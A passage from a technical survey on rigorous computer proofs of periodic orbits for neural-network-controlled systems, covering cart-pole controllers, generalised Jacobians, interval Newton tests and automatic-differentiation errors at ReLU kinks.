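Cyranka and colleagues do not prove that an orbit exists for any tree controller, so the claim remains untested for trees. Their method should in principle work for a tree if the orbit is isolated and avoids every threshold. The tree's output is constant between thresholds, so only the plant contributes to the derivative there, as when clipping fixes the pendulum's torque.

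## A cart and pole steered by a deep ReLU network

Cyranka and colleagues also prove that periodic orbits exist for a deep network that balances a pole on a cart. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a deep network controller. It uses the network's slopes, which the proof for the pendulum's 28-step orbit did not need because the torque there is at its limit at every state. The cart-and-pole orbits are small wobbles around the upright position, so the result matters more for its method than as evidence of a failure.

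### The task and its controllers

A cart moves along a track and carries a pole on a hinge. The pole starts near its hanging position, and the controller has to swing it up and keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Let x be the cart's position, θ the pole's angle from upright and F the force on the cart, which is ten times the controller's output and at most 10 in either direction. With a mass of 0.5 each for cart and pole, a pole length of 0.6 and a friction coefficient of 0.1, the equations of motion are

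θ″ = (−0.9θ′² sin θ cos θ + 58.92 sin θ + 6(F − 0.1x′) cos θ)/(2.4 − 0.9 cos² θ),

x″ = (−0.6θ′² sin θ + 14.73 sin θ cos θ + 4F − 0.4x′)/(4 − 1.5 cos² θ).

Cyranka and colleagues' appendix has the sum of the pole's mass and length in places where these equations have the product. The sum must be a misprint, because it would make the first denominator zero at some angles.

The reward for each step is cos θ, so an episode of 500 steps scores between −500 and 500. An episode ends early if the cart moves too far from the middle of the track. The training simulator uses the explicit Euler scheme with h = 0.01.

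The deep network was trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a network to return a single action for each state. Cyranka and colleagues used the TD3 implementation in the Stable-Baselines3 library and report hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons. These are the defaults in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.td3.policies*, which also uses ReLU in the hidden layers and squashes the output. CleanRL's *Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3)* reproduces the original TD3 code, where the squashing function is tanh. If the network follows these defaults, all its kinks come from the 700 hidden neurons, because tanh is smooth. Tanh's values also lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the simulator would never have to clip the action to that range.

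Cyranka and colleagues derived two simpler controllers from this network. One is a network with a single layer of 25 neurons, which they trained to imitate the deep network. The other is a formula of complexity 21, a measure of its length:

u = (6.76 sin θ + 3.62θ′)/(−0.75(3.25 sin θ + 0.66θ′)(9.13 sin θ + 1.20θ′) − 0.14).

The formula contains neither the cart's position nor its velocity, so it cannot bring a drifting cart back to the middle. When the pole hangs motionless, sin θ and θ′ are both 0 and the formula returns 0, so a cart and pole that start exactly at rest never move. The formula also has jumps. For example, its denominator is zero at sin θ = 0.5 and θ′ ≈ −2.67, where the clipped action switches from one limit to the other.

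### Fixing the sign of every neuron

The contraction test requires the closed loop to be smooth in a ball around the approximate orbit, and the code stops if it meets a kink. For a ReLU network, this means that at every state of the orbit, each of the 700 pre-activations (the weighted sums that the neurons pass to ReLU) must stay positive or stay negative over the whole ball. For an orbit with 74 states, 51,800 signs must stay fixed.

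In the first layer, a pre-activation changes by at most the radius of the ball times the sum of the absolute values of that neuron's weights. The condition holds if the pre-activation at the centre is farther from zero than this bound. In the second layer, interval arithmetic sums as many as 400 intervals from the first, so the computed range is usually wider than the true one. The program may therefore stop even though no neuron switches.

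The number of signs limits the size of the ball. If the 51,800 pre-activations were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the closest would typically be about 0.00002 from zero. The usual starting radius of 0.0001 would then be too large, so the program would have to shrink the ball.

Once all the signs are fixed, the network near each state is tanh of a single affine function of its inputs, so it has an ordinary derivative there.

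### The wobbles that the theorem proves

Cyranka and colleagues prove that the cart and pole steered by the deep network have a periodic orbit under both the explicit and the semi-implicit scheme, each with step sizes close to 0.01 and 0.005. They treat the step size as an unknown in all four proofs, and the resulting values are up to 2 per cent below the stated ones.

| Scheme | Stated h | Proven h | Steps | Duration | Largest tilt | Distance from target | Mean penalty |
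|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.01 | 0.009808 | 74 | 0.73 s | 3.5° | 0.042 | −0.892 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.01 | 0.009821 | 69 | 0.68 s | 3.0° | 0.036 | −0.914 |
| Explicit | 0.005 | 0.004972 | 141 | 0.70 s | 3.3° | 0.040 | −0.899 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.005 | 0.004909 | 138 | 0.68 s | 3.0° | 0.037 | −0.910 |

The appendix lists the last two step sizes as 0.0004972 and 0.0004909. The decimal point must be misplaced, since steps that small are far from 0.005 and would make the orbits last only 0.07 seconds.

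The distance from the target is the largest of |x′|, |θ| and |θ′|. It ignores the cart's position, so an orbit counts as persistent if the cart or the pole keeps moving, or the pole stays tilted. All four orbits stay at least 0.036 from the target. The penalty for a step is −cos θ + 0.5θ′² + 0.5x′², so the lowest possible penalty is −1, with the pole upright and everything at rest.

These orbits score nearly perfectly on the benchmark. The pole never tilts by more than 0.0614 radians, so every step earns a reward of at least 0.998, and 500 steps would score at least 499 out of 500. The theorem proves only that the network can fail to bring the pole completely to rest. This is much weaker than the pendulum results, where the controller lets the pendulum rotate forever.

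It also doesn't establish that an orbit exists at exactly h = 0.01, the step size used in training, or that the orbits are stable.

### Simulating one trajectory with intervals

For trajectories that don't repeat, Cyranka and colleagues use a simpler proof. They start from a very thin box around one state and run the simulator in interval arithmetic. Each step produces a box that must contain the true next state. If every box stays at least ε from the target until the end of the episode, the true trajectory is a persistent solution. The boxes also bound the total penalty.

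This argument needs no derivative, so in principle it still works at a kink. But the wrapping effect can make the boxes grow until they are too large to be useful.

Higher precision postpones this because the first box can be smaller. One pendulum solution of 1,000 steps, for a formula tuned with CMA-ES, needs at least 163 bits (about 49 decimal digits), an average loss of 0.163 bits per step. At that rate, the 53 bits of double precision would last about 325 steps.

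Cyranka and colleagues state a theorem about cart-and-pole solutions of 2,000 steps with h = 0.01. It gives lower bounds on the accumulated penalty. For the formula, the bounds are 266,000 under the explicit scheme and 377,000 under the semi-implicit one. For the 25-neuron network, they are 6,263 and 2.68 million, respectively.

Only the last of these agrees with their tables. The largest penalties they prove for the formula are 26,674 and 37,943, so the theorem's values are too high by a factor of ten. The figure of 6,263 is for a simulation with h = 0.0025, and the largest penalty they prove for the 25-neuron network under the explicit scheme with h = 0.01 is 519.

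The size of the penalties also depends on a change to the task. The search switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart goes too far, and in every solution listed for these controllers the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4. A penalty of 2.68 million over 2,000 steps corresponds to a typical speed of about 52 metres per second, if nearly all of the penalty comes from the cart. No real track would allow this, and the original benchmark would have ended the episode long before the cart reached that speed. The proofs do show that the cart runs away, which is a failure, but most of the penalty comes from motion after the cart would have reached the end of the track.

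### Why this fails for the deep network

Cyranka and colleagues could not compute rigorous penalties for the deep network's persistent solutions. They attribute this to the wrapping effect, which the network's width and the episode's length make much worse.

The width matters because interval arithmetic loses cancellation between neurons. Suppose 400 active neurons all respond to the same input, and each adds 0.05 or −0.05 times that input to a sum, with the signs chosen at random. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum typically changes by about as much as the input does. The interval calculation adds the absolute values and so allows for a change 20 times as large.

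Near the upright position, a change in the action changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.4 times as much over one 0.01-second step. If the computed interval for the action were 100 times as wide as the interval for the state, the box would grow about fortyfold per step. Each step would then lose more than five bits of precision, so 2,000 steps would need over 10,000 bits.

The proofs for periodic orbits avoid this problem because the program solves for all the states of an orbit at once. To see how large the problem can be, take the unstable plant x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k with the controller u = −2.5x. The closed loop is x_{k+1} = −0.5x_k, so every error halves at each step. Interval arithmetic computes 2x and −2.5x separately and adds their widths, which multiplies the width by 4.5. After 70 steps, a box of width 10⁻¹⁶ has grown to about 5 × 10²⁹, although the true states have moved closer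 together.

We now treat the 70 states as unknowns, with one equation for each step and the last state leading back to the first. The only solution is 0 at every step. The program computes the slopes 2 and −2.5 almost exactly, so they still partly cancel, giving a sum of −0.5. The inverse of the resulting matrix has absolute row sums of 2. If rounding leaves an error of at most 10⁻¹⁵ in each equation, the bound Y in the contraction test is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and it would be the same for 700 steps.

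This is also why the signs of the neurons matter so much. A neuron that might be on or off has a slope anywhere between 0 and 1, and slope intervals that wide would lose the cancellation again.

In principle, the same approach could work for a trajectory that doesn't repeat, by fixing the starting state and dropping the equation that closes the loop. For 2,000 steps of the cart and pole, there would be 8,000 unknowns and 1.4 million signs. The error bound would depend on how fast true trajectories move apart, but no longer on how much interval arithmetic overestimates that rate.

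### Are larger controllers more robust?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that the robustness of a controller rises with its number of parameters. (Their introduction describes the relationship as inverse, which contradicts both their data and their later discussion.) By robustness they mean that a controller keeps its average return when the simulator changes, and that it has no sets of starting states with extremely poor returns. Their mean returns for the cart and pole, with standard deviations over 100 episodes, support the first part:

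| Controller | Explicit, h = 0.01 (training) | Semi-implicit, h = 0.01 | Explicit, h = 0.005 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 334 ± 37 | 220 ± 97 | 632 ± 119 | 475 ± 194 |
| 25-neuron network | 333 ± 79 | 273 ± 129 | 684 ± 103 | 585 ± 229 |
| Deep network | 383 ± 9 | 381 ± 9 | 764 ± 18 | 761 ± 18 |

As with the pendulum, halving the step size roughly doubles the totals. When the starting states are the same, switching the scheme changes the deep network's return by 1.7 on average, compared with 87 for the 25-neuron network and 122 for the formula.

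The ranking is different for the worst cases. The next table gives the largest penalty that the search found over 2,000 steps, again without ending the episode when the cart leaves the track. These values come from ordinary simulation, so they can differ from the proven penalties above, and none of the deep network's values are proven.

| Controller | Explicit, h = 0.01 (training) | Semi-implicit, h = 0.01 | Explicit, h = 0.005 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.005 |
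|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 29,878 | 41,447 | 8,694 | 11,204 |
| 25-neuron network | 521 | 2,684,697 | 2,344 | 798,442 |
| Deep network | −227 | −307 | 1,182 | 396,075 |

Under the semi-implicit scheme with h = 0.005, the deep network's worst penalty is 35 times the formula's. With h = 0.01, the 25-neuron network does far worse than the formula, despite having many more parameters. A search can miss the worst case, so a low worst penalty is weaker evidence than a high one.

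Mean penalties at h = 0.01 don't consistently follow the order of size either. Under the training scheme, the 25-neuron network has a mean penalty of 404 and the deep network 426, a small difference given standard deviations of 148 and 72. The formula's mean is 2,257. Under the semi-implicit scheme, the deep network has the lowest mean, 336, while the 25-neuron network has a mean of 1,413 and a standard deviation of 9,670. A single episode with a penalty of about 97,000 would produce both numbers if the other 99 averaged about 440. The 25-neuron network may therefore be nearly as good as the deep one in most episodes and fail badly in a few.

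The pendulum results fit the claim better, because the deep network has the best worst-case return in all three simulators for which Cyranka and colleagues report one. But in the training simulator, the 10-neuron network's worst return is −927, slightly worse than the −874 of the much shorter Landajuela formula.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size. The small networks and most of the formulas are imitations of the deep networks, so some of the difference may come from the copying. The cart-pole formula lacks inputs describing the cart, so adding parameters alone would not stop the cart from drifting. There are only two tasks, and one training method produced both deep networks. A proper test would require training networks of several sizes from scratch, with the same inputs and several random seeds for each size.

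A deep network that works in simulation can also fail on a real machine. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a deep ReLU network with TD3 to swing up a pole on a laboratory cart. The network worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the voltage between nearly −10 and 10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped, a plastic wheel broke, and they had to stop the experiment after about two seconds. They later got a working controller by smoothing the network's output and varying the simulator's parameters during training.

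### Later existence proofs

As of December 2026, no published follow-up appears to prove a periodic orbit for another trained deep controller. The closest result concerns a language model. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, feeds a model with half a billion parameters the average of its token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), weighted by its next-token probabilities. This gives a map from 896 numbers to 896 numbers, with no plant or control task.

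Jones proves that this map has an orbit of period 8 by solving for all eight states at once, as Cyranka and colleagues do. The dense model Jones uses has smooth activations, so the proof doesn't have to check neuron signs. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its parts, the map can jump where the routing changes.

Jones also proves that the orbit attracts nearby states, which the cart-pole proofs do not show. This requires a bound on the product of the derivative matrices along the orbit. A matrix can enlarge some deviations at first even if repeated multiplication eventually shrinks them all to zero, so Jones bounds powers of the product instead. For two further orbits, of periods 2 and 3, the bounds on the first and second powers were too large, but those on the fourth and eighth were small enough. The neighbourhoods that Jones proves to be attracted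 to these two orbits have radii of 2⁻⁶⁸¹ and 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The same check could in principle be applied to the deep network's cart-pole orbits, since the closed loop is smooth around each of their states.

Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) proves by hand that a recurrent policy, one with an internal memory, settles into a unique cycle if its inputs repeat and its internal dynamics are dissipative. This is a general theorem, not a computed proof about one trained network. *Rhythmic neuromorphic control of a pendulum* (2025) also proves by hand that a cycle exists, for a pendulum under a controller modelled on nerve cells. *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a learned model to guess a periodic solution of the Mackey–Glass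 equation, in which the rate of change depends on past states, and interval arithmetic to prove that a true solution exists nearby. The learned model is not part of the system that the theorem describes.

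## When the solution lies exactly on a kink

The contraction test in the last two sections needs a ball around the guess that contains no kinks. If the solution lies on a kink, no such ball exists, and higher precision doesn't help. A modified test can still succeed if it uses all the slopes near the kink instead of a single derivative.

### A fixed point that crosses a kink

The function f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x) from the pendulum section belongs to a family with a parameter μ:

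f(x) = μ − 2·max(0, x).

If μ is negative, the fixed point is μ. The slope there is 0, so it is stable and nearby states reach it in one step. If μ is positive, the behaviour is the same as for μ = 1, with an unstable fixed point at μ/3 and a cycle between μ and −μ.

At μ = 0 the fixed point lies on the kink at 0, and the two states of the cycle have merged with it. A positive x goes to −2x and then to 0, while a negative x goes to 0 in one step. Every simulation reaches this fixed point within two steps, but the smooth contraction test cannot prove that it exists.

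Kinks also cause trouble when μ is slightly above 0. The fixed point then lies just to the right of the kink, so any ball that is centred to the left of the kink and contains the fixed point also contains the kink.

### The generalised Jacobian

*On the Inverse Function Theorem* (Clarke, 1976) replaces the derivative at a point x with a set of matrices, the generalised Jacobian ∂f(x). The set consists of all limits of derivatives of f along sequences of points that converge to x and at which f is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. Where f has a continuous derivative, the set contains only that derivative.

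The definition requires f to be Lipschitz near x, which means the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Such a function has a derivative almost everywhere, so suitable sequences always exist. A decision tree is not Lipschitz at a threshold, so the generalised Jacobian does not apply there.

Clarke proves that if every matrix in the generalised Jacobian ∂f(x) is invertible, then f has a Lipschitz inverse near x. One of Clarke's examples is F(x, y) = (|x| + y, 2x + |y|) at the origin, where both components have a kink. The generalised Jacobian there consists of the matrices [[s, 1], [2, t]] with s and t between −1 and 1. Their determinants, st − 2, lie between −3 and −1, so every matrix is invertible and F has a Lipschitz inverse near the origin.

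### Repeating the contraction argument

A fixed point of f is a zero of

G(x) = x − f(x) = x − μ + 2·max(0, x).

The slope of G is 1 to the left of the kink and 3 to the right, so ∂G(0) = [1, 3]. As before, the test uses the map T(x) = x − A·G(x). With A = 1/2, the slopes of T lie between 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so T at least halves the distance between any two points. This proves that G has exactly one zero. The explicit formula T(x) = (μ − |x|)/2 confirms that T is a contraction despite its kink. The factor of 1/2 does not depend on μ, so the same calculation works for every μ, including μ = 0.

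The choice of A matters more than at a smooth point. With A = 1, the inverse of the slope on the left, the slopes of T lie between −2 and 0, and the test fails. Any A between 0 and 2/3 works. In general, if the slopes fill an interval [a, b] with a > 0, A = 2/(a + b) gives the smallest contraction factor, (b − a)/(b + a). This factor is always below 1, so with one unknown the test can succeed whenever all the slopes have the same sign.

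For several unknowns, Y is the same as in the smooth test, and one bound replaces Z₀ and Z₂:

‖I − A·M‖ ≤ Z for every matrix M in ∂G(x) and every x in the ball.

As before, the ball contains exactly one zero if Z < 1 and Y/(1 − Z) is at most the radius. The old proof needed a continuous derivative only for the mean value inequality. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove a result that can replace it, namely that the Lipschitz constant of a function equals the largest norm of any matrix in its generalised Jacobian. Applied to T on the ball, this result shows that T multiplies every distance by at most Z.

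The argument still holds when a line crosses kinks at isolated points, because the change in G along the line is the integral of its slope, and isolated points don't affect an integral. A line could also run along a kink for its whole length, in which case G has no derivative anywhere on it. Clarke's proof handles this case by shifting the line slightly. On almost every parallel line, the points where G has no derivative have total length zero, so the argument applies there. Because G is continuous, the result also holds on the original line.

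Clarke's condition is weaker than the contraction test. In the two-dimensional example above, a natural choice for A is the inverse of the middle matrix, [[0, 1], [2, 0]]. The largest row sum of I − A·M is exactly 1, so the test narrowly fails. Measuring the first unknown in units of 0.7 reduces the largest row sum to about 0.71, so the test succeeds.

Clarke's proof also gives an existence test. In one dimension, if all slopes in a ball of radius r around x̄ have the same sign and absolute value at least δ, then G takes every value within rδ/2 of G(x̄) on the ball. G therefore has a zero in the ball if |G(x̄)| < rδ/2. For the family above, δ is 1. *Some quantitative results on Lipschitz inverse and implicit functions theorems* (Phien, 2012) gives further quantitative versions of Clarke's theorem.

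Cyranka and colleagues' code could use this test if it returned [0, 1] as the slope of an undecided ReLU instead of stopping with an error. This change would also help with orbits that only pass close to a kink, since the program would no longer have to shrink the ball until it excluded the kink. However, each undecided neuron widens the set of slopes, so Z may exceed 1 when many neurons are undecided.

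### Interval Newton and related tests

Earlier work on verified computing contains tests of this kind. Kearfott, for example, uses a Lipschitz set, which is a set of matrices such that, for any two points X₁ and X₂ in a box, F(X₂) − F(X₁) = A·(X₂ − X₁) for some A in the set. This definition does not involve derivatives.

*Non-Smooth Root Verification* (2002) gives the corresponding interval Newton theorem and credits it to a book by Neumaier. For a point x̌ in the box, let v be a box containing every solution d of A·d = −F(x̌) for every A in the set. If x̌ + v lies inside the original box, that box contains exactly one zero of F.

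For G with μ = 0, take the box [−0.2, 0.2] and the point −0.1, where G is −0.1. The range of slopes is [1, 3], so v runs from 0.033 to 0.1, and the new interval is [−0.067, 0]. It lies inside the box, which proves that G has exactly one zero in the box. Repeating the step from the middle of the new interval gives [−0.022, 0]. Every further step also reduces the width to a third, because the range of slopes stays at [1, 3] at the kink. For a smooth function, the range of slopes would narrow as the intervals shrank, so they would shrink faster and faster.

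The set of matrices may be larger than necessary. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) proves that a related test, named after Krawczyk, is valid for smooth functions with any convex set that contains their derivatives. Using too large a set can make such a test fail, but it can't produce a false proof.

One can also use only the slopes between x̌ and the other points of the box, which Kearfott calls a slope set. In the example this set is [1, 2.33], which is narrower than [1, 3]. But a test based on it proves only that a zero exists, not that it is unique, because the set may not include the slope between two possible zeros.

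Researchers developed several of these methods for complementarity problems, which have the form min(f(x), x) = 0. The left-hand side has a kink wherever f(x) = x. *Numerical validation of solutions of linear complementarity problems* (1999) gives two conditions that a computer can check, one proving that a box contains a solution and the other proving that it contains none. *Numerical validation of solutions of complementarity problems* (2002) uses a slope set to extend the existence test to nonlinear problems, even when f itself is not differentiable.

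### When the test should fail

The function f(x) = 2|x| also has its only fixed point at 0, on a kink. The slope of x − f(x) is 3 on the left and −1 on the right, so the generalised Jacobian is [−1, 3], which contains 0. No A works, because A would have to be positive for the slope 3 and negative for the slope −1.

This failure is justified. Adding a small constant c to f removes the fixed point if c is positive and splits it into two, at −c and c/3, if c is negative. A test that accepted f and tolerated small errors in it would therefore also accept functions that have no fixed point. The example also shows why the generalised Jacobian includes averages of the slopes on the two sides. Those slopes, 3 and −1, are both invertible, and only their averages include 0.

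The water tank from the first section is another such case. The level can rest anywhere between 0 and 1, including at 1, where the network has a kink. The slopes of x − g(x) at level 1 fill [0, 1], and the test fails because the solution is not isolated. Now suppose that a float valve also closes half the gap to 1 whenever the level is between 0 and 1, so that the next level is (x + 1)/2 below the kink and still 1 just above it. The slopes then fill [1/2, 1], and A = 1 gives a contraction factor of 1/2. The test now proves that 1 is the only resting level nearby, even though 1 is still on the kink.

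The test can also reject a solution that is unique. To look for cycles of two states in the μ family, we solve

G(x₀, x₁) = (x₀ − f(x₁), x₁ − f(x₀)) = 0.

At μ = 0 the only solution is (0, 0). The generalised Jacobian there consists of the matrices [[1, 2s], [2t, 1]] with s and t between 0 and 1. The test fails because the determinant, 1 − 4st, is zero when s = t = 1/2. As soon as μ rises above 0, there are three solutions, the fixed point and the cycle starting from either of its two states.

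### Why automatic differentiation can be wrong

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to a program one operation at a time, so it needs a convention for the slope at a kink. Libraries usually use 0 for ReLU, which leads to the error mentioned in the first section, where they compute a slope of 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0. At every nearby point, exactly one of the two neurons is on and the total slope is 1, but at x = 0 the library treats both as off.

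*Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) shows that the error can be large. Multiplying ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) by −9 and adding 10x gives x again, but the computed slope at 0 is 10 instead of 1. Assigning ReLU a different slope at 0 doesn't solve the problem, because different expressions need different slopes. A slope of 1/2 corrects both examples, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and correcting it requires a slope s with s² + s = 1, so s ≈ 0.618.

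*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) explains that any value can be used for ReLU's derivative at 0 if the aim is to be correct almost everywhere. Wrong derivatives also occur in practice. In an experiment in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024), two programs use ReLU to compute the largest of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but PyTorch can return a nonzero derivative for it.

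Such an error could invalidate a proof. For example, f(x) = 2|x| + 0.001 has no fixed point. If |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), automatic differentiation gives it slope 0 at the guess 0, so x − f(x) appears to have slope 1. A program that assumed this slope held throughout the ball would choose A = 1, find Y = 0.001 and Z = 0, and wrongly conclude that there is a fixed point within 0.001 of 0. Using the correct set of slopes, [−1, 3], prevents this.

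Kakade and Lee's algorithm avoids the wrong combinations. It picks a random direction and, at each kink, follows the branch the program would take after a tiny step in that direction. For functions with a single output, and under a condition on how the library codes its branches, it returns an element of the generalised Jacobian with probability one. It takes at most six times as long as computing the function. A contraction test could use this element to choose A, but would still need bounds on all the other elements.

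### General position

The chain rule can be applied at a kink by letting each ReLU whose input is exactly 0 have any slope in [0, 1], independently of the others, and collecting all the results. The resulting set can be larger than the generalised Jacobian. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its generalised Jacobian at 0 contains only 1, but the chain rule gives [0, 2]. Jordan and Dimakis identify the ReLU networks for which the two sets are equal.

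The collected set always contains the generalised Jacobian of a ReLU network, because each linear region next to the point corresponds to some choice of zeros and ones. The set is therefore safe to use in a contraction test, though it is sometimes larger than necessary. A single value from the set, such as the one automatic differentiation returns, may lie outside the generalised Jacobian.

The two sets are equal if the network is in general position. This means that, for a network with a d-dimensional input space and any k of its neurons, the inputs at which all k pre-activations are exactly 0 form a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k. In two dimensions, for example, each neuron switches along a bent line. Two of these lines can cross only at isolated points, and no three can meet at the same point.

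Jordan and Dimakis prove that for a network in general position, the two sets are equal at every input, including every kink. The main step is to show that an input where exactly k neurons switch touches 2^k linear regions. Every on/off combination of those neurons therefore occurs nearby, so each choice of zeros and ones gives the true derivative in one of these regions.

The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is not in general position, because it has one input and both neurons switch at 0. Adding a small bias, as in ReLU(x + 0.001) − ReLU(−x), moves one switching point to −0.001 and leaves the other at 0. Both neurons are on between these points, so the slope is 2 there and 1 elsewhere. At x = 0, automatic differentiation returns 1, which belongs to the generalised Jacobian [1, 2]. The bias makes the chain rule correct but also gives the function two real kinks.

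A companion theorem states that, for a given architecture, the set of weights for which the network is not in general position has measure zero. The first theorem has no exceptions among the inputs, so it applies even when an orbit lands on a kink.

However, a property that holds for almost every network can fail for a particular one. The exceptions have measure zero, but so does the set of weights that a computer can store, and designers often choose special weights. Suppose a designer leaves out all biases so that the action is zero at the origin, which is often the target state. Every neuron in the first layer then switches at the origin. If there are more of these neurons than inputs, the network is not in general position, and the problem occurs at the state the controller is supposed to reach.

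Checking general position directly also takes a lot of computation. In a network with four inputs and 700 neurons, general position requires that no five neurons switch at the same input, and there are about 1.4 trillion groups of five to check. For a proof about one orbit, enclosing the slopes is easier and doesn't require general position.

Lee and colleagues extend their theorem about weights to cover kinks. They show that if every neuron has a bias, automatic differentiation with respect to the weights and biases returns an element of the generalised Jacobian there. The result doesn't extend to derivatives with respect to the state, because a change in the state shifts many neurons' pre-activations together, whereas changing the biases can shift each one separately.

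### Enclosing the slopes over a whole box

A contraction test needs the slopes at every point of the ball. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) encloses them in two passes through the network. The forward pass bounds every pre-activation over the box. A neuron has slope 1 if both its bounds are positive, slope 0 if both are negative, and a slope anywhere in [0, 1] otherwise.

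The backward pass starts with the weights of the last layer and multiplies by slopes and weights, layer by layer. At an undecided neuron it must bound a product J·δ, where J is the derivative from the later layers and δ is the neuron's slope. The product always lies between 0 and J, but if J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, an interval calculation gives the range [−1.5, 1.5] whatever J is. Shi and colleagues enclose the product between the lines (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2, which are half as far apart as the interval's ends. They prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

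Their results show how much the size of the box matters. The table gives upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer. The interval method is RecurJac, an earlier algorithm, and the exact values come from Jordan and Dimakis's method.

| Half-width of the box | Intervals | Straight lines | Straight lines with splitting | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
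| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 15.71 |
| 0.1 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 | not found in 1,000 s |
| 0.2 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 | not found in 1,000 s |

At a half-width of 0.2, the straight-line bound without splitting is worse than the product of the layer norms, 33.02. For the smallest box, all methods agree to two decimals, which is encouraging for contraction tests because their balls are usually much smaller still. But those tests need a bound on I − A·M for the whole closed loop, so bounding only the size of the network's slopes is not enough. The backward pass also bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately, and a test could use those bounds.

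Whether the result counts as a proof depends partly on how the program splits an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. Shi and colleagues leave out a strip of about 10⁻⁹ on each side of the kink, so they could miss a very thin linear region that lies entirely inside it. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) splits with strict inequalities, so it leaves out only the kink itself. This is safe because the generalised Jacobian at the kink consists of averages of slopes from the neighbouring regions.

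The second detail is rounding. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that Jordan and Dimakis's method is exact in theory but runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can make its results inaccurate. Their own program encloses the generalised Jacobian using intervals rounded outward. They prove that its bounds on the Lipschitz constant can be made as tight as desired for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position. The program is slower as a result, and they describe their method as not scalable.

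### Tests that need only continuity

Some existence tests don't use slopes. With one unknown, a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other has a zero in between. Miranda's theorem extends this to n unknowns. Let F be continuous on a box, and suppose that for each i, the component Fᵢ is at most 0 on the face where xᵢ is smallest and at least 0 on the face where xᵢ is largest. Then F has a zero in the box.

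This settles the two-state problem at μ = 0, where the contraction test failed. The function's first component is x₀ + 2·max(0, x₁). Take the box in which x₀ and x₁ both run from −0.3 to 0.1. Where x₀ = −0.3, the first component is at most −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and where x₀ = 0.1, it is at least 0.1. The same holds for the second component with x₀ and x₁ swapped, so the function has a zero in the box. The conclusion still holds if μ changes by up to 0.1 in either direction.

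The theorem does not determine how many zeros the box contains, which is one for μ = −0.05 and three for μ = 0.05. It also does not establish that the solution is a true cycle. At μ = 0, the solution is only the fixed point, counted as a cycle of two equal states. To prove a true cycle, one would need a box in which the ranges of x₀ and x₁ don't overlap.

The topological degree is a more general tool, an integer that depends only on the values of F on the boundary of the box and is defined whenever F has no zero on that boundary. If the degree is not 0, the box contains a zero of F. When F is smooth and its derivative is invertible at each zero, the degree is the number of zeros where the derivative has a positive determinant minus the number where the determinant is negative. In the two-state problem with a small positive μ, the two solutions from the cycle count +1 each and the fixed point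 counts −1, so the degree is 1. With a small negative μ, the single solution counts +1. The degree doesn't change as μ passes through 0, so a solution also exists at μ = 0.

For x − 2|x| on [−1, 1], the values at the ends are −3 and −1. They have the same sign, so the degree is 0 and doesn't prove that a zero exists. The function does have a zero at x = 0, but no such proof should be expected, because shifting the function down slightly removes that zero. Kearfott's *On Existence and Uniqueness Verification for Non-Smooth Functions* (2002) discusses these questions for equations with kinks, and its record lists the topological degree among its subjects.

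The degree also helps with finding a guess to test. Radons, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *An Open Newton Method for Piecewise Smooth Systems*, use it to analyse a Newton method that keeps the kinks. Each step replaces the smooth operations with their tangents, leaves every absolute value unchanged and moves to the nearest zero of the resulting piecewise linear function. In their example with two unknowns, points arbitrarily close to the solution have generalised Jacobians that contain only singular matrices. The usual Newton step for non-smooth functions does not exist at such points, but theirs does. Their step can take a lot of computation, because deciding whether a piecewise linear system has any solution is NP-complete.

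All these tests still require continuity. Under the decision tree, the tank's level rises by 0.5 when it is below 0.5 and falls by 0.5 otherwise. The function x − g(x) therefore jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the threshold and is never zero, so the tank has no resting level.

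## ReLU recurrent networks: finding cycles region by region

A recurrent network feeds its output back as its next input, so it is a dynamical system without a separate plant. With ReLU neurons, its step is affine within each linear region. If we know the order in which a cycle visits the regions, we can find its states by solving a linear system.

### The formula for a cycle

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study piecewise-linear recurrent networks. Without external input, such a network updates a state z of n numbers by

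z_{t+1} = A·z_t + W·ReLU(z_t) + h,

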